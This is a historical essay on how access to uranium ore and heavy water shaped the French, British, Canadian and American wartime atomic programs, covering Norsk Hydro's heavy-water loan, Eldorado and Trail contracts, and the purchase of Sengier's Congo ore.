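# Uranium ore and heavy water as chokepoints in the wartime atomic programs

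## What a wartime atomic program needed, and how much of it

Between 1939 and 1945, France, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all worked on some scale to get usable energy or a weapon from nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Most of these wartime atomic programs never got beyond laboratory work. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counted about 90 piles (the wartime word for a nuclear reactor, or for a test assembly on the way to one) that physicists in six countries had built by the end of 1946. Roughly 60 were in the United States and some 20 in Germany. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, went on to build factories, at a cost of nearly $2 billion, and it alone had bombs by August 1945.

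All of these programs needed uranium. Those that wanted a reactor also needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. In 1939 rich uranium ore came from very few mines, and heavy water, the best moderator, came from a single factory in Norway. Whether control of the mines and the factory explains the outcome depends first on how much uranium went into a bomb, how much more a reactor took, and how those amounts compared with what miners were then digging up.

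### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235 and 99.3 percent is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, releasing two or three neutrons and millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction. If, on average, at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. Physicists call that average k, the multiplication factor, and say a pile is critical when k reaches 1. Uranium-238 hinders the reaction because it usually absorbs neutrons without splitting.

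One way around the problem is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural level. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them using a weight difference of little more than one percent. That took enormous installations at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Once the material exists, the bomb is fairly simple. A veteran of the project recalls in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009) that the physicists trusted the design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a test. *The atomic bomb* (2026) attributes the lack of a test to scarcity, since only about 64 kg of enriched uranium was available, and both explanations can be true.

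The other way uses the unwanted isotope, uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into plutonium, an element that splits about as readily as uranium-235. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore makes bomb material, and chemists can separate the plutonium from the spent fuel because it is a different element. This route avoids enrichment, but it needs a large reactor and a bomb that is harder to design. Reactor plutonium contains traces of plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons and would have made the simple Hiroshima design fizzle. The builders had to invent another design, which they tested in the New Mexico desert before the attack on Nagasaki.

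Either way, the program starts with natural uranium.

### What a moderator does

Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million meters per second, and uranium-238 is likely to capture them as they slow down. But by Reed's figures, a neutron that has slowed to a couple of thousand meters per second is over 200 times as likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Natural uranium contains about 140 uranium-238 nuclei for each uranium-235 nucleus, so a slow neutron in it is roughly 1.4 times as likely to cause fission as to be captured by uranium-238.

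With 1.4 fissions for every capture in uranium-238, some 58 percent of the slow neutrons cause a fission. Each fission yields about 2.4 new neutrons, so each fission leads to about 1.4 new ones. Captures in uranium-235 lower that number a little. The narrow margin above 1 has to make up for every neutron that leaks out of the pile or is absorbed by the moderator, the containers or impurities.

The test piles that Enrico Fermi's group built in New York and Chicago in 1942 show how few neutrons a pile could spare. Reed gives k for each as if the pile were infinitely large, so the amount of uranium doesn't affect the comparison. With uranium oxide in iron cans, k was about 0.87. Using pressed lumps of oxide without the cans raised it to 0.918. Very pure oxide from the Mallinckrodt chemical company took it past 1, better graphite brought it to 1.039, and replacing some of the oxide with uranium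 metal gave about 1.09. A program with plenty of ore could still fail if it lacked good feed material, the refined oxide or metal that a reactor or an enrichment plant can use.

A good moderator absorbs few neutrons and has light nuclei, so that a neutron loses much of its speed at each collision. Ordinary water slows neutrons very well, but its hydrogen also captures them. In heavy water the hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus already contains a neutron and rarely absorbs another. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) dates the first observation of this low absorption to 1937, in Copenhagen, before fission was discovered. It lists heavy water, ultra-pure graphite and beryllium as the only practical moderators for natural uranium. Graphite is common and cheap, but small amounts of boron or cadmium ruin it, and German physicists ruled it out in 1941 after measuring a sample that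 was probably contaminated.

The choice of moderator also changes how much uranium a pile needs. A program that could get several tons of heavy water could build a pile with less uranium than a graphite pile required. CP-1, the graphite pile in which Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, held 385.5 short tons of graphite, about 40 short tons of uranium oxide and just over 6 short tons of uranium metal. ZEEP, a Canadian pile that went critical in September 1945, used about 5 tons of heavy water and 15 tons of oxide.

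### The supply in 1939

Before the war, uranium was largely a by-product of mining for radium, which forms as uranium decays and sold for tens of dollars a milligram. The leftover uranium went mostly to potters and glassmakers as a coloring agent. They used about 140 tons of black oxide (U3O8, the form in which dealers and governments usually counted their stocks) a year, and it sold for $4.52 a kilogram in 1941. Photographers bought a little as uranium nitrate.

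Producers had a surplus of uranium. By 1937 Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, had thirty years' supply and stopped mining. Its Canadian rival Eldorado, which worked a deposit at Great Bear Lake near the Arctic Circle, closed its mine in June 1940 with five years' stock. Glazes remained a normal use of uranium until the government needed the metal. According to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, the United States then declared it an essential defence material, and its use in ceramics and glass ceased.

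Four places had concentrated deposits of any size, and they differed widely in ore grade, the share of an ore's weight that is uranium oxide. The best Shinkolobwe ore was 65 percent uranium oxide or more. Even the 2,000 or so tons the company had set aside as too poor to process held up to 20 percent. Great Bear Lake ore averaged about 1 percent, with one vein at 5 percent. On the Colorado Plateau, miners dug carnotite for its vanadium, used to harden steel, and left behind sands with about 0.25 percent uranium oxide. Kenneth Nichols, the American army engineer who later bought the Congo ore, recalled that after the war his colleagues considered 0.3 percent ore a good find.

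Uranium output varied widely between sources. In one recorded year the Congo delivered about 1,000 tons of ore containing nearly 700 tons of oxide. Before the war, Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, could produce 27 tons of oxide a month, or a little over 300 tons a year at full capacity. Joachimsthal in Bohemia, where commercial uranium mining had begun around 1850, produced only 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year, and its reserves were too small to allow much more. Colorado had uranium but no industry to extract it.

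Heavy water was far scarcer. American laboratories had been able to get it by the gram since 1933, but only the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro made it by the kilogram, at its Vemork plant, for scientific customers. Waltham puts Norsk Hydro's 1935 price at about 50 cents a gram, a tenth of the American price but more than a hundred times the price of black oxide. In March 1940 the plant's entire stock was 185 kg. Four years later, CP-3, the first American heavy-water reactor, needed about 6,300 kg.

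### From ore to bomb

One ton of the best Congo ore, at 65 percent black oxide (U3O8), contains 650 kg of the oxide. The three uranium atoms in U3O8 weigh about 714 units and the eight oxygen atoms 128, so uranium makes up 85 percent of the oxide, or about 550 kg. Only 0.7 percent of that uranium, or 3.9 kg, is uranium-235. By the same calculation, one ton of Colorado sand contains 15 grams of uranium-235.

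According to calculations Reed published in 2014, one Hiroshima-type bomb required about 8,300 kg of natural uranium, and one Nagasaki-type bomb, with about 6 kg of plutonium, required passing about 24,000 kg through a reactor. The table converts both amounts to ore, assuming no losses in milling.

| Ore | Oxide content | Uranium metal per ton of ore | Uranium-235 per ton of ore | Ore for 8,300 kg of uranium | Ore for 24,000 kg of uranium |
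|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe, best ore | 65% | 550 kg | 3.9 kg | 15 tons | 43 tons |
| Shinkolobwe, rejected ore | up to 20% | 170 kg | 1.2 kg | 49 tons | 141 tons |
| Great Bear Lake | about 1% | 8.5 kg | 60 g | 980 tons | 2,800 tons |
| Colorado Plateau sands | about 0.25% | 2.1 kg | 15 g | 3,900 tons | 11,300 tons |

The Hiroshima figure is best read as a minimum. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, so 8,300 kg contains only 58 kg of it, about as much as the bomb's whole charge weighed. The calculation therefore seems to assume that the plants recovered nearly all of the uranium-235. In practice, plants leave some in their waste, and one that recovered half would have needed twice as much natural uranium. The difference between the two bombs' uranium needs was therefore probably less than threefold.

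The Nagasaki figure is of a different kind. Six kilograms of plutonium from 24,000 kg of uranium is one part in 4,000, and the reactor consumes very little of the rest. According to the veteran's memoir, making a gram of plutonium uses up roughly a gram of uranium-235. But 24,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 168 kg of uranium-235, and the reactor burns only about 4 percent of that before workers remove the fuel. Leaving the fuel in longer would produce more plutonium per ton, but with more of the unwanted plutonium-240 in it.

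Low-grade deposits were still usable because mills could concentrate the ore, but this required more plant, labor and time. By the end of 1946, American buyers had acquired about 344,000 tons of Colorado tailings to get about 1,224 tons of oxide. Less than 1,900 tons of the best Congo ore would have contained the same amount.

### Why a reactor's first load is so large

A country with only 24,000 kg of uranium metal could not have made a plutonium bomb using graphite as the moderator, because that was too little uranium to start a useful reactor.

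A pile needed tons of uranium partly because neutrons escape through its surface while fissions happen throughout its volume, so a small pile loses too large a share of its neutrons to become critical. CP-1 needed its 40-odd tons of uranium oxide and metal just to become critical, and Fermi then ran it at about half a watt.

A production reactor also needed a lot of uranium because it ran at high power, and the heat had to be spread over enough metal to keep the fuel from melting. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, so a reactor running at one megawatt for a day splits about a gram of uranium-235 and makes slightly less than a gram of plutonium. Making six kilograms of plutonium therefore takes more than 6,000 megawatt-days. CP-1, at half a watt, would have needed over thirty million years. The X-10 pile at Oak Ridge, which reached 4 megawatts in 1944, would have needed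 more than four years. Each production reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, ran at 250 megawatts and could make that amount in about four weeks.

X-10 shows that a reactor's fuel load is only loosely related to its output. Reed reports that it went critical with about 30 short tons of uranium metal and could hold about 120 short tons (109 metric tons). When production stopped in January 1945, the chemists had extracted just over 320 grams of plutonium, about a nineteenth of the amount needed for one bomb. A reactor could also need more uranium than planned. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, xenon, a fission by-product that strongly absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel and suppressed the reaction. The engineers fixed this by adding more uranium.

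A graphite reactor therefore needed about a hundred tons of uranium metal before it could produce any plutonium. In the prewar trade, one year's pottery glaze used 140 tons of oxide, which contained enough uranium to fill X-10, but Joachimsthal at its prewar rate would have taken six to nine years to supply that much. In 1940 Union Minière's director, Edgar Sengier, shipped roughly 1,200 tons of ore to New York, half of Shinkolobwe's store by the National Park Service's account. It held more than 600 tons of uranium, enough to fill X-10 five times. The American army wanted still more for an industrial program. Its first target, set in 1942, was about 1,500 tons of black oxide by the middle of 1944.

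### Four tests of a chokepoint

Scarcity alone does not make a material decisive. A chokepoint, in the sense that matters here, is an input that passes four tests:

1. Need: every known route to the goal requires it.
2. Few sources: it comes from a small number of places.
3. Replacement: nobody can find a substitute in the time available.
4. Control: one side can hold the sources or destroy them.

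Chilean nitrate met three of these conditions but not the other. Around 1900, as Waltham describes, the world depended on Chile's deposits for fertilizer, and explosives makers needed nitrate too. The mines lay in one distant country, and when war came in 1914 the British navy could keep their cargoes from German ports. Nitrate was therefore needed, had few sources and could be controlled. But Fritz Haber had already found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, German industry expanded the process during the war, and Germany fought on for four years. The same search for artificial fertilizer had led to the founding of Norsk Hydro.

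Uranium as an element had no substitute, but poorer ore could replace rich ore, given a few years. In a postwar estimate, the US Geological Survey put known domestic reserves in ore with more than 0.1 percent uranium at 2,800 tons of uranium (probably short tons), nearly all of it on the Colorado Plateau. On the wartime figures that is enough for about a hundred plutonium bombs, and the estimate left out several recent discoveries. The country lacked a cheap way to treat such ore. The New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* reported that in December 1949 Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced that his staff had developed one, and that the supply, uncertain two years before, was now adequate. This came too late for a country that wanted a bomb by 1945, which could use poorer ore only to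 supplement ore from the Congo.

Heavy water was indispensable only to a program that was counting on a reactor and had given up graphite, as the German program had by 1941. Enrichment requires no moderator, and a reactor can use graphite as its moderator instead.

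## France, Britain and Canada: early access and later dependence on the United States

In the spring of 1940 a small group of physicists in Paris held eight tons of uranium oxide and the world's entire stock of heavy water. Five years later one of them was building Canada's first reactor with heavy water that the United States had supplied. The group lost its lead when Germany invaded Norway and France. It is less clear whether Britain and Canada failed to regain it for lack of materials or lack of money, because the American government bought up Canada's uranium and heavy water in 1942 but was also outspending its allies on everything else.

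### The Paris group secures both materials

In March 1939, Frédéric Joliot and his assistants Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, at the Collège de France, published the first evidence that a uranium nucleus releases new neutrons when it splits. In early May they registered three secret patents in the name of the state fund that had paid for much of their research. Two described a reactor with a moderator, coolant, control rods and shielding, and the third dealt with explosives.

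Joliot then approached Union Minière, which kept more than 1,000 tons of uranium oxide in Belgium. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who later worked with Halban in Montreal, describes the deal in Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues' *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (1995). On 13 May 1939 the two sides drafted an agreement to exploit the reactor patents jointly and exclusively. War broke out before they could ratify it, but the company lent the group eight tons of oxide. Goldschmidt claims that no competitor yet had uranium by the ton. This is nearly right, but Reed reports that George Thomson was experimenting with about a ton in London that same summer.

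Eight tons was far more than the group could use. The six test piles it built between March 1939 and January 1940 held at most about 300 kg of oxide. None could sustain a reaction, because the moderator was ordinary water or paraffin wax. Late in 1939 the group also built a graphite column in Grenoble, five feet square and ten feet high, and measured too much neutron absorption in it as well. That left heavy water as the Paris group's only option. Waltham attributes the graphite result to impurities, which also misled German physicists.

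Norsk Hydro was then making about 10 kg of heavy water a month. In January 1940 the German chemical company IG Farben, which held shares in the firm, had offered to buy the whole stock but would not say what it was for, and the Norwegians refused. A French bank held most of the shares, and Raoul Dautry, the French armaments minister, sent one of its executives, Jacques Allier, to Oslo. On 9 March Norsk Hydro's general manager, Axel Aubert, agreed to lend France the entire stock of 185 kg free of charge, to be paid for or returned after the war. If the first experiments succeeded, the company would also reserve all its future output for France, and could probably raise production five- or tenfold. In return it would get 15 percent of the profits from any resulting technology.

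Allier booked seats on flights to both Amsterdam and Scotland and pretended to load the heavy water onto the Amsterdam plane. German fighters forced that plane down at Hamburg, where a search found nothing. The 26 cans flew to Scotland in two lots and reached Paris by 18 March. The French secret service had worried about Halban, who came from Austria, and Kowarski, who came from Russia, so both men agreed to live under guard on islands off the French coast during the mission. American officials later had similar doubts about Halban.

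The claim on future output potentially mattered more than the cans. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, quoted by Waltham, later wrote that France would almost certainly have achieved the first chain reaction if the war had not intervened. That looks optimistic given Norsk Hydro's rate of production. A reactor turned out to need at least 3 tons of heavy water, and at 10 kg a month the plant would have taken more than twenty years to make what the cans did not supply. At ten times that rate it would have taken a little over two years, so even if the expansion had been immediate, Paris would have had enough in the summer of 1942 at the earliest, a few months before Fermi's graphite pile went critical in Chicago. Without the war, though, Fermi might not have had the money to build his pile so soon.

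### From Bordeaux to Cambridge

Germany invaded Norway three weeks after the cans of heavy water reached Paris, which ended France's claim on Norwegian output. It then invaded France before the group had its heavy-water experiment ready. Dautry sent the heavy water to England and the uranium oxide to Morocco, where it lay in an unused gallery of a phosphate mine until the end of the war.

Halban first drove the heavy water to central France, with his wife and small daughter in the front of the car, a gram of radium in the back, and the cans of heavy water in between to absorb the radiation. He stored the cans in a women's prison and then in the condemned cell of another prison. When the order came to leave, convicts serving life sentences carried them out. At Bordeaux the Earl of Suffolk, a British scientific liaison officer, had the cans strapped to pallets on the deck of the *Broompark*,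 a coal ship, so that they would float free if it sank. A mine sank the ship next to the *Broompark*. Joliot, who stayed in France, told his questioners that the heavy water had been on the sunken ship.

Halban and Kowarski set up again at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and ran their experiment in December 1940. They put the heavy water and about a ton of uranium oxide into an aluminum sphere, which they spun at 20 revolutions a minute in a water bath to keep the contents mixed. Reed gives the sphere's size as 60 cm. That must be the radius if the sphere held everything, since a sphere 60 cm across would hold only 113 liters and the heavy water alone takes up about 160.

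Halban and Kowarski found that each initial neutron produced 1.06 new ones in one set of measurements and 1.05 in another, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The sphere was too small to become critical, but the figures implied that a larger volume of the same mixture would. They estimated that this would take 3 to 6 tons of heavy water, or 16 to 32 times what they had.

This was the first good evidence that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction, nearly a year and a half before a German group in Leipzig got a similar result. Until then British physicists had concentrated on a uranium-235 bomb and given reactors little thought. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, which coordinated British uranium research, devoted one of the two parts of its report to the French work and pointed out that such a reactor could make plutonium. Goldschmidt argues that the report, and therefore the Norwegian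 loan, influenced Roosevelt's decision that October to give uranium research the highest priority. Reed also calls the Maud report the most important stimulus to the American project that summer, but he stresses its account of a bomb, which did not depend on heavy water.

The Cambridge result also made the cans less valuable. Goldschmidt notes that they now represented about one twenty-fifth of the heavy water a reactor needed, and Britain had no source for the rest. The British shelved a plan by Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's main chemical company, to make heavy water on an industrial scale, and asked the United States for supplies instead. The Maud report concluded that Halban and Kowarski had done all they could with what they had brought, and recommended letting them work in America. Washington refused to admit the team to the Chicago laboratory in 1942, so Churchill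 agreed to send it to Canada. The team reached Montreal in early 1943, still with its 185 kg of heavy water.

### American contracts for Canada's uranium

Canada had a uranium mine at Great Bear Lake, a refinery at Port Hope, and North America's largest electrolytic hydrogen plant at Trail, British Columbia. By the time Halban's team arrived, the American government had contracts covering all three.

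In May 1941 the mining company Eldorado sold six or eight tons of uranium oxide to the chairman of Roosevelt's uranium committee, according to an extract from Robert Bothwell's history of the company in *Use of Canadian Uranium*, published by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. An order for 60 tons in March 1942 was enough to reopen the mine. Eldorado contracted to supply 350 tons on 16 July 1942 and another 500 tons on 22 December, for delivery by the end of 1944. (These are probably short tons.) Both contracts were exclusive, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *At the Port Radium dock, sacks of uranium concentrate await shipment*. The three 1942 orders totalled 910 tons of oxide. Another extract published by the Coalition gives an American estimate from early 1942 that the mine, once reopened, could produce up to 300 tons of good ore a year.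 At that rate, the orders amounted to more than three years of output.

The refinery became a bottleneck as well. The American army had also bought rich Congo ore that was stored in New York, and only Port Hope could refine it quickly. Congo and Canadian ore needed different treatment, so Eldorado agreed to put even the 350-ton order aside until it had finished the Congo work, as the Coalition's extracts from Bothwell explain.

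Canadian scientists needed far less uranium oxide. ZEEP, the reactor they eventually built, took 15 tons, less than 2 percent of what the Americans had ordered. In Ottawa, George Laurence and Weldon Sargent had been trying since 1940 to build a graphite pile with about a ton of oxide, which they packed in paper coffee bags. They never got k above about 0.9, and more ore would not have solved the problem. Nuclear Heritage's *The Establishment of the Montreal Laboratories and the Evolution to Chalk River* attributes the failure to impurities in both the uranium and the carbon, at a time when American laboratories were starting to get much purer supplies.

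British officials saw early that they might lose access to Canadian uranium. On 15 June 1942 the British High Commissioner and two scientists told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the first country with a uranium bomb would win the war, and urged him to bring Eldorado under government control. They envisaged Britain, the United States and Canada eventually controlling it together. C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions and supply, accepted the idea. A secret cabinet order of 15 July set aside $4.9 million to buy a controlling share. Eldorado signed the 350-ton American contract the next day.

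It is unclear how much the Canadian and British governments knew about these contracts. Howe mentioned Eldorado's contract with the American army in a letter that August. But Wilfrid Eggleston, in a history of the Canadian program that the Coalition also excerpts, writes that for a time the Canadian government could not find out what Eldorado's managers had agreed to. The British government is unlikely to have known more. The matter became pressing in mid-1943, six months after the second large contract, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, and Colonel Nichols went to Ottawa to discuss the uranium supply.

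Eggleston thought Ottawa had all the bargaining power because it could expropriate the company whenever it chose. It did so in January 1944. Time later reported that the secret purpose was to guarantee the Allies enough uranium.

### Trail and the American heavy-water plants

In February 1941 Canada's National Research Council, acting for the British government, made the first inquiry about heavy water from Trail when it asked the smelting company Cominco whether it could make some. Andrews (1971), in *Cominco and the Manhattan Project*, used the company's files to show how the negotiations then passed to the Americans and almost failed. In July 1941 Hugh Taylor, a British-born scientist at Princeton, offered on behalf of the US government to buy 2,000 pounds within a year at $5 to $10 a pound. But Cominco had recently paid an American supplier the equivalent of $1,130 a pound for five grams.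 An English inventor also held a patent that might require royalties.

Selwyn Blaylock, Cominco's president, refused to risk a loss. Taylor stopped writing, and nearly four months passed before a visiting British scientist told Blaylock that Taylor thought things were going badly. Blaylock and Taylor met at Trail in January 1942 and agreed on the main terms in four days.

By July 1942 the estimated cost had risen to between $1 million and $5 million, all of it American money. Blaylock asked Howe whether to reserve some of the heavy water for Canada. Howe said Canada would not need any, and Blaylock signed a preliminary contract on 1 August. That summer Churchill was arranging to send Halban's team to Canada to develop a heavy-water reactor. The final contract, in November, gave the United States the wartime output at cost.

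The Trail process began with ordinary water, which contains about 0.015 percent heavy water. The water ran down through towers while hydrogen from the existing plant rose through it in the presence of a platinum catalyst. Deuterium moved from the gas into the water, because at equilibrium the water holds three or four times as much of it. Four stages of towers raised the concentration to about 2.3 percent. Three stages of electrolysis then drove off ordinary hydrogen faster than deuterium, leaving water that was 99.8 percent heavy.

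The Manhattan District's *The P-9 Project*, the American army's history of its heavy-water program, dates construction at Trail from September 1942 to June 1943 and puts the cost at $2.6 million. Waltham gives $2.8 million, plus about $700,000 a year to run the plant, and says production started in January 1944.

Trail alone could not supply enough heavy water for American plans. In November 1942 Groves recruited the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium works. DuPont intended to use graphite but wanted heavy water as a backup, and projected that it would need 3 short tons a month, according to *Morgantown Ordnance Works*, a page on the hobby site Abandoned. Harold Urey, the discoverer of deuterium, also favored heavy water. The Nuclear Museum reports that he imagined a fairly simple reactor that would use 10 tons of it as both moderator and coolant. DuPont added three heavy water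 plants at existing American munitions works, which had surplus steam. The plants distilled ordinary water in eight stages, separating out the heavy water because it boils at a slightly higher temperature, and a unit at Morgantown finished the product by electrolysis.

| Plant | Main method | Planned output, short tons a month | Construction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail, British Columbia | Hydrogen-water exchange and electrolysis | 0.5 | September 1942 |
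| Morgantown, West Virginia | Distillation | 0.4 | January 1943 |
| Wabash River, Indiana | Distillation | 1.2 | January 1943 |
| Alabama | Distillation | 0.8 | February 1943 |

The planned total of 2.9 short tons a month almost matches DuPont's projection. The Morgantown plant cost about $3.5 million and the Indiana plant about $8 million.

In November 1942, C. J. Mackenzie, the head of Canada's National Research Council, asked the Americans to give the Montreal laboratory the first year's output of heavy water from Trail, then the only one of the four heavy-water plants under construction. *Blaylock's Bomb* (Verzuh, 2015) puts that output at six short tons, about 5.5 metric tons. By the Cambridge estimate, this was enough for one reactor, so whichever laboratory got it would probably build the first heavy-water reactor.

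In late December 1942, three weeks after Fermi's graphite pile went critical, Roosevelt limited the exchange of nuclear information with Britain and Canada to basic science. Although the Montreal team had a well-equipped laboratory, it spent 1943 in what Goldschmidt calls demoralizing inaction. Late that summer, the Chicago group got permission to build a heavy-water pile of its own.

### The Quebec Agreement and the first heavy-water reactors

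Churchill pressed Roosevelt about the broken exchange at each of their meetings in 1943, and on 19 August, at Quebec, the two men signed an agreement to resume it. The Quebec Agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee with authority to allocate scarce materials. Its American, British and Canadian members included Howe. Goldschmidt traces the policy of jointly buying up the world's uranium to Quebec, although the Combined Development Trust, which did the buying, was not created until June 1944.

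Britain had a seat on the committee but received no ore for its own use during the war. A British government file described by History Commons refers to a wartime decision to allocate all the uranium in Allied hands to the United States. The first tons of heavy water also went to Chicago, where CP-3, the first heavy-water reactor, went critical on 15 May 1944.

CP-3 needed 6.3 metric tons of heavy water. At its planned rate, Trail would have made only about 2 tons between January and mid-May, which does not support Waltham's statement that its output was sufficient for the reactor. The three American plants, which had started up during 1943, must have supplied most of the rest. By 1944, then, heavy water was no longer so scarce that supplying a reactor in Chicago ruled out supplying one in Canada.

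In April 1944 the Combined Policy Committee approved NRX, a large heavy-water reactor in Canada that would run on American heavy water and uranium metal. It was designed for 10 megawatts and built at Chalk River, Ontario. Kowarski first led the construction of a much smaller pile, ZEEP, which went critical on 5 September 1945, three days after Japan's formal surrender. ZEEP was the first reactor to operate outside the United States. NRX went critical in July 1947.

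France built its first reactor without American materials. Allier had kept a photograph of the 1940 agreement through the occupation, and in 1945 he used it to reopen talks with the Norwegians. In 1946 France paid for the original 185 kg of heavy water and ordered five more tons, later increased to seven. The reactor went critical in December 1948 with this heavy water and about half of the oxide that Dautry had sent to Morocco. The Paris group had therefore held enough uranium for a reactor in 1940 and lacked only heavy water.

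Goldschmidt estimates that a French reactor using graphite instead of heavy water would have taken at least three years longer, because it would have needed nearly ten times as much uranium and prospectors found ore in France only in late 1948.

### How much the shortage weakened Britain

The loss of Trail's heavy water probably delayed the first Canadian reactor by less than a year. If Mackenzie's request had succeeded and the plant had run at its planned rate from January 1944, Montreal would have had the five tons of heavy water for ZEEP by about the end of 1944, roughly nine months before the reactor started. A reactor like ZEEP produced almost no power, so it made almost no plutonium. Even NRX, at its full power of 10 megawatts, would have needed more than 600 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

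The shortage also does not explain why 1943 was such a bad year in Montreal, since Trail produced nothing until January 1944. Lack of information was a more immediate problem. The team was supposed to start on the theory of a heavy-water reactor as soon as it arrived, building on American calculations for graphite piles, but according to Waltham it could begin only after two members visited Chicago in January 1944. Some of the trouble was internal. The Nuclear Museum describes Halban as a poor administrator who worked badly with the National Research Council.

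Britain's other route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, needed no heavy water, and the theoretical minimum of natural uranium for one bomb was not much more than Union Minière had lent Joliot in 1939. The obstacle was the factories. The Americans, explaining to the Canadians why they were restricting information, wrote that neither Canada nor Britain could produce plutonium or uranium-235 in time to use it in the war. The argument was convenient for Washington, but it was correct. Britain had shelved its only plan for a heavy-water plant, while the United States spent more than $14 million on Trail and two of its three domestic heavy-water plants as insurance for a plutonium program that in the end used only graphite.

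Mistrust began before there was any heavy water to divide, and more uranium in Montreal would not have removed any of its causes. When Washington refused to admit Halban's team to Chicago in 1942, the FBI objected to foreigners on a defense project. Waltham adds that the British program's links with ICI caused concern because ICI was a rival of DuPont. Both sides expected reactors to be commercially valuable after the war, and the French had patented theirs in 1939. Roosevelt's advisers also told him that he now needed British help much less, and that sole possession of the bomb would make the United States more powerful.

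Canada's materials might still have been useful in bargaining. Mackenzie later judged that the Americans could have built a bomb without Canadian ore, and they probably could have, since they had 1,200 tons of Congo ore in New York. The Port Hope refinery was harder to replace in 1942 and 1943, because the army had nowhere else to refine that ore quickly. A threat to delay the work might have won Montreal a share of the heavy water, or at least the reports from Chicago. But by the time the exchange broke down, Howe had declined any heavy water for Canada and Eldorado had signed both of its large contracts.

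## How the United States obtained the Congo's uranium ore

The Congo ore that supplied the Port Hope refinery in 1942 and 1943 had been in New York since the end of 1940. Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, sent it there on his own initiative, and the American government took almost two years to buy it. The National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York* concludes that without ore from the Congo, the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, arguably could not have produced the bombs dropped on Japan. Testing that claim requires knowing how much uranium each source had delivered by the summer of 1945, but the usual totals run to the end of 1946 and include much ore that arrived after the war.

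### Two shipments to Staten Island

In May 1939 Sengier visited a fellow director, Lord Stonehaven, in London. Stonehaven arranged for him to meet Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, and Major General Hastings Ismay. Union Minière had about 59 tons of uranium concentrate in Britain, and the government could have bought it all for £19,000 but bought one ton. As Sengier left, Tizard warned him that he held "something that may mean a catastrophe to your country and mine" if an enemy got it.

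General Groves probably gave this conversation too much credit. In a passage of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *The most important source of uranium ore during the war years* (2025), he wrote that the Allies might not have been first with the bomb but for a chance meeting between a Belgian and an Englishman. Joliot was negotiating with Union Minière in the same month, so Sengier would have heard about fission anyway. Sengier also left the ore in the Congo for another fifteen months, and moved it only after Germany had occupied Belgium and he feared that it would take over the Congo too. The National Park Service adds that he wanted to protect the company's assets and perhaps find a higher bidder.

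Sengier had gone to New York in September 1939 with authority to run the business if Belgium lost contact with the Congo. In August 1940 he ordered part of the ore shipped to the United States through a subsidiary, African Metals Corporation. A first load of 470 tons left Lobito, in Portuguese Angola, in September, and a second of 669 tons left in October. Both had reached New York by December. The ore sat in a warehouse near the Bayonne Bridge on Staten Island, in 2,006 steel drums openly labeled as uranium ore from the Belgian Congo.

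Writers give this stock as 1,139, 1,200 or 1,250 tons. Most of the difference comes from the units, since 1,139 metric tons is 1,256 short tons. The National Park Service says this was half of Shinkolobwe's store, which is roughly right for the richest ore only. The mine also had large heaps of poorer ore, which the American army bought later.

### Nichols buys the ore

Early in 1942 American officials asked Sengier for cobalt. He suggested they should be more interested in his uranium, but nobody took up the offer. The State Department officials he met could not have known what it was worth, because the department learned of the bomb project only in February 1945.

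On 9 July 1942 the S-1 Executive Committee, the civilian body then directing American uranium research, decided that it had no immediate use for more ore beyond the 60 short tons of oxide already on order from Eldorado. In August it learned that Boris Pregel, a dealer who acted for both Eldorado and Union Minière, wanted to buy 500 short tons of Sengier's ore and had applied for a license to export it to Canada. The committee realized that Eldorado might be filling its order with Sengier's ore from Staten Island instead of ore from the Arctic. On 11 September Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, asked the army to control uranium exports.

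Sengier in effect sold the ore a week later. On 15 September John Ruhoff, a chemical engineer working for the army, got him to release 100 short tons for testing at Port Hope. On 18 September Colonel Nichols went to Sengier's office in Manhattan, and the two men agreed on terms, which Nichols wrote in eight sentences on a yellow legal pad. The United States would buy the ore on Staten Island, have first claim on another 3,000 short tons in the Congo, and pay to ship, store and refine it. African Metals would keep the radium. Five days later they set a price of $1.60 a pound, of which $1 went to African Metals and 60 cents to Eldorado for refining. They signed formal contracts on 19 October.

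African Metals Corporation (1942) made a further offer in a letter to the army's district engineer on 6 November. It gave him an option on 106 short tons of sodium uranate, a partly refined product with about 83 percent oxide, at $1.55 a pound. It also offered about 1,150 short tons of ore from the stock that the army was then moving to a government depot. This ore tonnage almost exactly matches what remained of the Staten Island ore after the first 100 tons, so the army seems to have bought the drums in two stages. The company asked to be free to sell a by-product that it called R-1, almost certainly the radium, in Britain and its dominions.

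### What the contracts covered

The army signed five main ore contracts with African Metals between December 1942 and December 1943. The table gives final quantities, including later amendments.

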